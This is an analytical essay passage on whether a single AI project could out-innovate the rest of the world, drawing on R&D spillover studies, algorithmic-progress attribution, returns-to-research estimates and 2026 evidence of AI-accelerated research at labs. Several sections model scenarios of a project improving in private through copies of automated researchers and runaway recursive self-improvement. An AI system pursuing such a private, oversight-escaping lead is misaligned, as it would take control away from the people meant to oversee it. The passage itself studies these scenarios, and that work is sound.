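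Eaton and Kortum estimated that the United States owed about 60% of its productivity growth to its own research. The figure was around 35% for Japan and between 11% and 16% for Germany, France and the United Kingdom. An earlier version of the paper, *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994), put the American figure at about half. Even the leading research economy therefore got 40% to 50% of its productivity growth from research elsewhere. But the sources were fairly few, as American and Japanese research together drove at least two-thirds of the growth in each of the five countries.

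Estimates vary with the method used. Keller reports that the economists David Coe and Elhanan Helpman related a country's productivity to its own research and to research in the countries it imports from. This method gives a foreign share of only about 21% for the seven largest rich economies, compared with 60% for smaller rich countries, but it may miss ideas that spread by means other than trade. Keller puts the foreign share at 90% or more for most countries in the world.

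Size explains much of the pattern, because the larger a country's share of the world economy, the less there is to learn from elsewhere. But small countries' own research contributes more to their growth than their size suggests. The Netherlands produced 2.2% of the combined output of a group of eight rich countries, while its own research accounted for about 4.7% of its productivity growth. People seem to get more use from research done nearby. Some knowledge passes only from person to person, and Keller found that the spread of technology falls by half with every 1,200 kilometres.

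By these numbers, if a firm does 1% of American research and its ideas help it no more than they help anyone else in the country, its own share is roughly 1% of 60%, or 0.6%. Doubling this, to allow for a firm's better use of its own work, gives a little over 1%. Yudkowsky's example of a 1% share was therefore a sensible guess for a large firm whose needs are as broad as the economy's. Most firms use a much narrower range of technology, and studies of firms have found a higher share.

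### What firms get from each other's research

A firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas and hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects for American companies. They found that the helpful effect was much larger, and that society's total return on research spending was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. To check that one firm's research caused another's gains, they used changes in state and federal tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to other firms' success.

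Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They measured how close two firms are in technology by listing the share of each firm's patents in each of 426 classes. If *T_i* is the list for firm *i*, then

*closeness of i and j* = (*T_i·T_j*)/(|*T_i*| |*T_j*|)

The closeness of two firms' research is 1 when they patent in the same proportions across classes and 0 when their patents never fall in the same class. For each firm, the researchers added up all other firms' accumulated research spending, weighted by this closeness. They calculated a second total weighted by similarity in sales, to capture research by competitors. They then tested how a firm's market value, patents and productivity varied with the two totals. An extra dollar of research brought a return of 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm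 that spent it.

Across all firms, the research benefits given to others must equal the benefits received from others, though the two can differ for any one firm. If all firms were alike and each spent one more dollar on research, each would gain 13.6 cents from its own dollar and 44.1 cents from the other firms' spending. Its own research would account for about 24% of its gain. This is much more than 1%, because firms choose research that suits their own products.

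The true figure is probably lower. The sample contains only publicly traded companies with at least one patent, so it leaves out what firms learn from universities, young companies and laboratories abroad. A firm's private return can also include sales taken from competitors, which don't add to progress. Still, a firm could produce a fifth of the progress it uses but only a tiny fraction of the world's. Multiplying its research output by five would then raise its own rate of progress by 80%, yet leave it far from out-innovating everyone else.

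### Which changes made language models more efficient

AI researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. By one widely used estimate, the computation needed fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this reduction.

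The researchers trained small transformers and removed one modern feature at a time, such as a newer way of encoding each word's position. Most features saved less than half of the computation, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network called an LSTM, but together the features gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. So far, the results seem to fit Hanson's picture of many improvements that each help a little.

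The result changed when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two kinds of network at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the computation typical of a notable model in 2023 gave 352-fold. In 2022, DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Correcting this also mattered more at large scale, and gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues included contributed a factor of about 2.6, which brought the combined gain to 3,360-fold.

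Because these gains multiply, their shares are naturally measured in logarithms. The transformer accounts for ln 352/ln 3,360, or 72%, of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and the two large changes together account for 88%. Of the full estimated 22,000-fold gain, the two changes account for about 72%, and the rest could include a long tail of small improvements. On either measure, progress was far lumpier than it was for Hanson's locomotives.

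The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped at less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation to which Gundlach and colleagues extended the results. When they varied the gap between the two trends by up to 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain.

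Measured progress also depends on the starting point. Between 2017 and 2023, it could keep rising without new inventions, because developers were spending more on computation, which widened the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A better method may therefore have little effect until someone can afford to run it at full size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which improved algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training computation allows. In that case, one brilliant idea would not be enough for a project that hopes to improve in private.

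More recent progress looks less lumpy. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which Dwarkesh Patel and his colleague Han combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. Better recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and better text by a factor of 12. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the biggest jump came before the period they measured. The text improved because people collected more of the web and filtered it better, which is close to what Lenat and Hanson meant by content.

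Patel and Han trained very small models, which gain more from careful filtering than large ones do. They also warned that many changes to the recipe were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their test could not show. Their result covers only the first stage of training, and they noted that much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

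Data also has many suppliers. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which provides training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and practice tasks. A laboratory that buys these from specialists depends on outsiders, as Hanson described.

### Where the parts of one model came from

The 2025 recipe in Patel and Han's experiment was OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. It is a good model to analyze because Ai2 publishes its data, code and methods, so one can look up where each technique came from.

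| Technique in OLMo 2 | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets the network compare all the words in a passage directly | Google, 2017 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the network's settings during training | University of Freiburg, 2017 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Improves the layers between the comparison steps | Google, 2020 |
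| Rotary positions | Tells the network where each word stands | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 |
| Reordered normalisation | Makes training more stable | Microsoft, 2021 |
| Z-loss | Stops the network's output scores from growing too large | Google, by 2022 |
| QK-norm | Stops the comparison scores from growing too large | Google, 2023, after an earlier version in 2020 |

None of the eight came from Ai2. Most of the text for the main training stage came from a collection filtered by a large consortium that included a few Ai2 researchers. Ai2's own work was choosing and testing the combination, preparing a special mix of text for the last part of training, and finding out why earlier runs had become unstable. Its share was well above zero, but most of the progress it used came from outside, as Hanson's second step predicts.

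A published model is a favourable case for Hanson, because a laboratory that shares everything has good reason to build on what others have shared. The leading companies no longer publish most of their methods, so an outsider can't draw up the same table for their models.

The table also shows that outside innovation can be concentrated, since about half of the techniques came from Google. The concentration is greater if one weights inventions by their effect. The transformer came from Google and the 2022 correction came from DeepMind, both part of Alphabet, so by Gundlach and colleagues' count one corporate group was behind 88% of the reconstructed gain in training efficiency. This overstates Alphabet's part, because the transformer combined earlier inventions. Its attention mechanism grew out of work in Montreal in 2014, and it used a method from Microsoft for training deep networks. Even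 so, the premise that many parties make the progress fits the number of inventions in AI better than their value.

Alphabet published both advances, and OpenAI used one of them, the transformer, to build GPT-2 and, later, ChatGPT. A company can therefore make most of the important discoveries in a field without leaving everyone else behind or having the best product.

### How much belongs to one company

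The most direct evidence on secret methods comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected test scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in scores came from the amount of training computation, progress shared by all developers over time, each developer's own methods, and peculiarities of individual models.

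Shared progress reduced the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold over the period. The differences between companies were larger, with the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, needing about one-sixtieth of the computation that small developers needed for the same score. So companies have methods that others lack, and these can matter a great deal for small models. But the methods aren't very dependable, because two models from the same company could easily differ 40-fold in efficiency.

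At the top of the range, computation mattered most. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, Meta's best model at the start of the period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. They measured performance by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, greater computation added 2.9 points, shared progress added 0.7, and differences in company methods added 0.3, while factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3. Excluding computation and the model-specific factors, company methods account for 0.3 of the remaining 1.0 points, or 30%.

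The 0.3 measures OpenAI's lead over Meta, so that share isn't quite OpenAI's own. Compared with small developers, OpenAI's advantage was 0.8, which would put its share at a little over half. But this estimate has a standard error of 0.7, so OpenAI's real advantage could be close to zero. Outsiders also had to guess the training computation for most of the secretive companies' models, and the main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering.

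A company's advantage also includes more than its own inventions. Microsoft, for example, trained the first of its small Phi models partly on text that an OpenAI model had written. The comparison can also understate what a company invented, because a secret that several leading companies discover separately looks like shared progress. The comparison begins in late 2022, so it leaves out the transformer and everything else that developers already had by then. Including them would make any one company's share smaller.

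If a company made 30% of the progress in the training methods it uses, its share would still be far above the 1% in Yudkowsky's example. A tool that made its researchers two and a half times as productive would raise that share to more than half, if nobody else had the tool. But training methods are a small part of technology, and they were not the main reason that GPT-4.5 beat Llama 2. The training computation of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period. Part of this growth came from spending more money, and much of the rest depended on better chips, which the AI companies mostly bought from others.

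## Replacing outside researchers with copies of an AI

A company that makes 30% of the progress in its own training methods depends on outsiders for the other 70%, and it can't hire them all. Good researchers take decades to educate, and most already work for somebody else. An AI system that could do the work of a human AI researcher would remove this limit. It would be expensive to train, but each further copy would need only the computing power to run it. The main reply to Hanson is that the company could then put copies to work on the thousands of small problems it now leaves to outsiders.

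### Doing more of the work inside

The reasoning comes from Yudkowsky's November 2008 essay "Total Nano Domination", which compares Engelbart, who had to buy his chips and power, with a project that does more for itself. The essay is mainly about molecular manufacturing, a hoped-for technology for building things atom by atom.

If each advance leads to 1.5 others worldwide, a project that makes a tenth of these has a factor *k* of only 0.15. If it makes half of them, its *k* is 0.75, and one advance leads to a total of four, counting itself, before the chain dies out. The project's *k* passes 1 only if it makes more than two-thirds of them, and it could then keep improving without anybody else. Running copies of an automated researcher is one way for a project to raise its share from a tenth to that level.

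Yudkowsky used the example of a better battery to show why races would become less stable as projects absorb their suppliers. A battery that works 50% better in the laboratory is usually too hard or too expensive to manufacture. If factories could rebuild anything immediately, a defence minister who heard about one might have five minutes before a rival's weapons used it.

His most extreme example involves researchers as well as factories. Several teams are racing to make working emulations of human brains, in a world that already has molecular manufacturing and extremely fast computers. One team succeeds a day before the rest. Its emulated researchers run at 10,000 times human speed, so they do about 347 days of work in 50 minutes. Within an hour they may have raised their speed to 100,000 times human, which would let them do more than eleven years of work in the next hour. Even if they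 never got any faster, a one-day lead would give them 27 years of research.

In a second version, all the teams have emulations, and one team finds a way to run them 50% faster, 50 minutes before its rivals do. Those 50 minutes give it about half a year more research time than the others. If its researchers use the time to find two more 50% speedups, they will be running at 33,750 times human speed when the rivals reach 15,000.

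Yudkowsky did not believe this scenario would happen. He expected a world with such computers to produce a dangerous AI by cruder methods first. He also listed conditions that would prevent the result. If emulations arrived while computers could run them at only a hundredth of human speed, the first team would gain no special advantage. And if the teams traded enough results that each got most of its research from the others, a 50% advantage would not build up much. The second condition is close to Hanson's position, so the example shows what would follow if a project stopped depending on outsiders, but not that any project will stop.

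The example also assumes that researchers spend all their time thinking. If an improvement needs a day-long test on real equipment, thinking faster doesn't shorten the test.

### How many copies would be enough

Ten researchers rarely finish work ten times as fast as one, because they duplicate each other's efforts, wait for each other's results and spend time explaining things. Economists allow for this parallelisation penalty by counting the output of *N* researchers working at the same time as *N^λ*, where *λ* is below 1. Speed has no such penalty, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast finishes each step sooner and can then begin the next. Yudkowsky objected on these grounds to Hanson's growth model, which treated speed and numbers as a single quantity.

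*N* copies that work at *v* times human speed therefore produce more than *H* outside researchers when

*v·N^λ* > *H^λ*

If *λ* is 0.5, a group's research output is its speed multiplied by the square root of its size. At human speed, 100,000 human researchers produce about 316 units and 10,000 copies produce only 100. At 50 times human speed, the copies produce 5,000, nearly sixteen times the humans' output. They match the humans' output at a little over three times human speed.

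| Copies | Speed | *λ* | Output of the copies | Output of 100,000 humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 316 |
| 500,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 707 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.7 | 31,500 | 3,160 |

The groups in the second and third rows do the same total amount of thinking, but the smaller, faster group produces seven times as much. A severe penalty therefore helps a project that can run its copies faster, because the penalty holds back a large human community more than a small group of fast copies.

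The formula assumes that each copy is as skilled as the average outsider and that researchers are the only scarce input. It also assumes that copies of one model duplicate each other's work no more than different people do, and that the outsiders have no automated researchers of their own. If any of these assumptions fails, the project needs more copies or more speed.

The right value of *H* depends on the claim. To out-innovate everybody else in AI software, a project has to beat the world's other AI researchers. To out-innovate the rest of the world economy, it has to beat researchers in every field, along with the engineers, mechanics and shop managers who make most of Hanson's small improvements. If these people do as much as ten million full-time researchers, their output at a *λ* of 0.5 is 3,162, and 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed would still beat them in this calculation. But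 the assumption that only researchers are scarce is much harder to believe for the whole economy, because improving something like a steel mill also requires access to one.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated both sides of the comparison for AI software. The largest AI conference of 2023 had 16,000 attendees, and the fourteen major ones had 63,000 in total, though some people attended more than one. Most researchers attend none of these, so Eth and Davidson estimated that there are hundreds of thousands worldwide, the vast majority of whom do not work on the most advanced systems.

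Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson calculated that the computers that trained a leading model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. This number grows as models get larger. Under the usual rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text, a developer with a hundred times as much computing power would train a model about ten times as big on ten times as much text. Each copy of the bigger model would take about ten times as much computing power to run, so the computers that trained it could run about ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

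But they warned that the first automated researchers might think for thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, too few to satisfy the condition. The shortfall would not last long if efficiency kept improving about fourfold a year, the rate Eth and Davidson estimated.

Copies also have advantages that the formula leaves out. They can work day and night, start from a shared research plan and return to a saved version of themselves. A company can switch its computers to a different problem at once, while a human expert takes years to retrain in a new subject. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of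 thousands.

### When better software means more researchers

So far the number of copies has been held fixed. But AI researchers work on AI software, and more efficient software lets the same computers run more copies. Their research then increases the supply of researchers, so a project might accelerate without buying more chips.

Eth and Davidson illustrated this with a toy model in which AI systems write papers. One system writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings last 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings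 would fit into eight months, so the toy model must stop being accurate before then.

The general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it,

*growth rate of A* = *θ·A^(−β)·I^λ*

*A* is the level of technology, here software efficiency, and *I* is research effort. The constant *θ* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* is the parallelisation penalty, and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, for example, doubling the software's efficiency halves the percentage rate at which a team of fixed size improves it.

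In ordinary research, *I* depends on how many people a field employs. But if a project has a fixed number of computers and automated researchers do all the work, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them. Research effort then rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

*growth rate of A* ∝ *A^(λ − β)*

The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research, determines whether progress accelerates. If *r* is above 1, *λ* is greater than *β* and the exponent is positive, so every improvement raises the growth rate. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, and if *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

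Eth and Davidson defined *r* as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They counted a gain in an AI's ability as a doubling of software if it helped research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson ignored the parallelisation penalty, which sets *λ* to 1, and assumed that the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The penalty makes this acceleration more gradual. If *r* is still 3 but *λ* is 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, rather than 63%.

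*r* doesn't depend on how large the project is compared with everyone else, so it can't settle the dispute with Hanson by itself. A small laboratory with an *r* of 2 could accelerate for months and still produce less than the outside world. With enough copies, a laboratory with an *r* of 0.7 could out-innovate everyone else on its first day and then slow down. Rivals with their own automated researchers would also have a similar *r*. A high *r* matters mainly because it lets a project that starts ahead increase its research output without help.

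### Is *r* above 1?

Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software. For image recognition, they compared the efficiency of training methods with the number of people publishing on the subject. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The median efficiency of those algorithms had grown by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7%.

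| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and the estimate for it has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson thought the true value for AI software could be up to twice as high because developers also improve models after training, and perhaps twice as high again because newer models can do things that older ones can't. Their best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4. Davidson had earlier estimated an *r* of about 7 for computer hardware, though that figure may be too high.

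These numbers are weak. Erdil and colleagues explained that nobody knows which researchers to count. For computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the best chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrow count may grow much faster. They also reported that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming effort makes no difference. Researchers can't use such data to estimate precisely how much effort matters.

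Another problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. If larger experiments produced much of the progress, attributing all of it to researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high for a project that can't buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the amount of computation, so some of the measured gain in efficiency would not have appeared on a fixed set of computers. These corrections lower the estimate, while Eth and Davidson's adjustments for abilities raise it, and nobody has measured either well.

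Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models whose ranges fall on both sides of 1, and lists serious faults in the underlying data. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* said in July 2026 that the least certain link was how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They called their numbers very loose and a first draft, but could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

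In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than the economists' equations suggest, because those equations leave out how long each round of the loop takes. A laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into a new model and put that model to work before the next round can benefit. If each round takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, however large the gains. Growth can still be faster than exponential under these conditions, but in a race between projects the length of a round could matter as much as *r*.

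### Help with research by late 2026

Laboratories have begun automating their own research, although economists still disagree. Several kinds of evidence indicate how much of it they have automated, but some of this evidence is easy to mistake for evidence of faster progress.

OpenAI introduced a self-improvement score with its model GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), the Sol version scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The test covers tasks such as finding faults in research systems, making chips run programs faster, running experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The score is therefore not a pass rate, and it doesn't mean that AI can do 57.9% of OpenAI's research.

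In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development on models, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). In the same month OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher was March 2028. Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and got something close to full automation by the end of 2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

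When AI does part of a project's work, the speedup is limited by the part that people still do. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take 74% as long and go 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 95%, the project would go 20 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest to automate.

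Counts of output have a different fault, which is that they can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, still argued that by standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*.

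Companies have also surveyed their staff about how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that one such survey gave little evidence about the risk, because few people had answered it, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

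METR's main measure combines many tests into one index of capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

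Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't verify its statement that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration. Little is public about the other companies either. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented a report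 on the companies' work towards self-improving AI as a rare look at the subject.

Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that report.

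METR's figures also allow a rough check of the own share, *s*. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72 to Anthropic's rate of progress. That gain equals *s*(*m* − 1), where *m* is now the factor by which AI multiplied the researchers' output. If Anthropic had previously made only 1% of the progress it used, *m* would have to be 73, and nobody claims anything close. If its share was 30%, as Mertens and colleagues' figures suggest for OpenAI, *m* would be 3.4, which is much more plausible.

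Anthropic's share would then have risen to 59%, so it would be making more of the progress in its training methods than everyone else combined. But this calculation assumes that outside progress did not speed up, and outsiders have AI too. If outside progress had sped up by 40%, *m* would be about 2.5 and the new share only 43%. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of research, and these tests have clear answers.

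A doubling of speed does not by itself amount to the runaway process in the feedback model, because a new tool may give people a large, permanent benefit without being any better at producing the next one. Huxiu describes AIDE², a system that ran without people for eight days and made seven successive improvements to itself, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. Nobody had shown that the later versions were better at making improvements than the earlier ones. Testing that would mean giving the old and new versions the same computers and time and comparing what each discovers.

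### Mathematics as a test

If copies of an AI can replace a research community anywhere, they should do it first in mathematics. Mathematicians need colleagues, but no factories and few experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof. METR noted that in August 2026 two of its researchers were examining records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security to see whether language models had made such discoveries more frequent. A higher rate alone would not show that one project had out-innovated the field, because mathematicians everywhere can use the models too.

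Proving a famous conjecture is a clearer test. If one company's models prove a conjecture that specialists have worked on for decades, the company has out-innovated those specialists on that problem. The new step comes from inside the company, and the published mathematics its models can build on is also available to the specialists.

A proof of this kind would count against the idea that a large and varied human community must always beat a single project.

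Solving a famous conjecture would tell us much less about a company's share of mathematics as a whole. A famous conjecture is the kind of large, well-defined prize a company would pick, but mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that explain the answers. A company could solve several famous problems and still do little of this work.

It is harder to decide who produced an innovation when a company sells access to its models. Suppose three mathematicians choose a problem, pay to use a model that supplies the main ideas, then check and publish the proof. Either the company or the mathematicians could claim the innovation. A company that sells access to a good automated researcher might soon produce most of the new results in a field, if credit goes to the source of the ideas. But if credit goes to whoever directs the work and can use the results, selling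 access helps the rest of the world keep up. To out-innovate everyone by both measures, a company would have to keep its best model to itself and give up the revenue from selling access.

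## Can copies of one model stand in for many different contributors?

Ten thousand copies of an automated researcher could do the work of many people, but people outside a project contribute more than labour. Their different training and interests give them different ideas, and they know about particular uses, such as what goes wrong with a program in a busy hospital. They also choose independently among competing attempts, so one laboratory may keep working on a method that another has given up on.

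Copies of one model can supply the labour of many contributors, though the parallelisation penalty limits how much the extra labour adds. They don't supply new knowledge of particular uses, because a fresh copy knows only what the original knew. It is harder to judge whether they can supply different ideas and independent selection, since a project can try to make its copies disagree and compete.

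### Why variety might matter

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never reaches any central office. It consists of facts about particular times and places that only people on the spot know. One example was a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though few of them know why it is scarce. Hayek was arguing against central planning, and wrote more about using resources well than about invention. But a closed project faces the same problem as a central planner if it tries to improve products that other people use.

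Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures evolve, argued in "Innovation in the Collective Brain" (2016) that innovations come mostly from people combining existing ideas, making small improvements and having lucky accidents, and rarely from lone geniuses. On their account, a population innovates faster when more of its members are connected, when they pass on what they know more accurately, and when they vary more in what they do. A project's copies would be better connected than any human population and could pass on what they learned almost perfectly, but they might vary less.

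Hanson made a similar point about Engelbart, whose small team lacked the thousands of insights that a large community of builders and users would have had. Some of those insights need no great talent, since a user may find a fault by trying something the designers never thought of.

### Coordination inside one very large system

In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson added that an AI more powerful than the rest of the world would have to be "extremely capable at managing its now-enormous internal coordination problems". He was thinking of large organisations, which he described as already superintelligent compared with a single person. They are hard to control, he wrote, and their leaders enrich themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Competition between organisations keeps these losses tolerable, but a system that had outgrown everyone else would have no competitors.

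The usual reply is that companies are hard to run because employees have their own aims, which copies of an AI need not have. Training adjusts every part of a neural network to serve one measure of success, and no chief executive can do that to a workforce. A discovery inside one project could also reach every copy within seconds, while ideas often take years to cross a border.

These replies are good on conflicting aims and slow communication, but somebody still has to decide what all the copies should work on and notice which of their results are wrong. If 10,000 copies each produced ten words a second, together they would write a long novel's worth of text every second, and no single copy could read it all. Most would have to work from summaries, which leave things out, as reports to Hayek's central planners did. Training every copy towards the same measure of success makes them easier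 to coordinate, but probably also makes them more alike.

### One large innovator or several smaller ones

One reader of the 2008 debate put the question more clearly by asking whether an AI's rate of innovation rises faster than its size. If it does, the largest AI could keep pulling ahead even if it traded away everything it discovered. The reader then suggested a better comparison, between one large AI and several smaller ones with the same total size. This removes the advantage of having more resources and isolates the question of which arrangement uses them better.

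Small laboratories working separately may waste effort by researching the same things. Suppose ten laboratories each solve 100 problems a year, chosen at random from a list of 1,000 without coordinating. On average they solve 1,000 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 651 different problems, while one laboratory ten times as big could divide up the list and solve all 1,000. If the list has 10,000 problems, the ten laboratories solve about 956 different ones, compared with 1,000 for the large laboratory. Duplication therefore wastes less effort when there are more problems to choose from.

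A single organisation is more likely to go wrong when it chooses what to pursue. A sound but odd-looking proposal might have a 30% chance of persuading any one judge. If ten laboratories judge it independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. If the judges are ten copies that always agree, the chance stays at 30%. Independent judges also waste money, because a worthless proposal with a 10% chance of fooling each of them would find a backer 65% of the time.

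Which arrangement does better therefore depends on how easy it is to tell good work from bad. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so a large organisation can try thousands of unpromising ideas and lose little by misjudging them. When an idea takes years of use to evaluate, independent judges are worth much more.

### Do copies have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of many language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar to each other, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most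 of the answers compared it to a river.

The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme, but Jiang and colleagues offered 0.11 only as a reference point for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that even answers expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 if they responded to the same request, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, since neither team had human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that an AI had written most of them.

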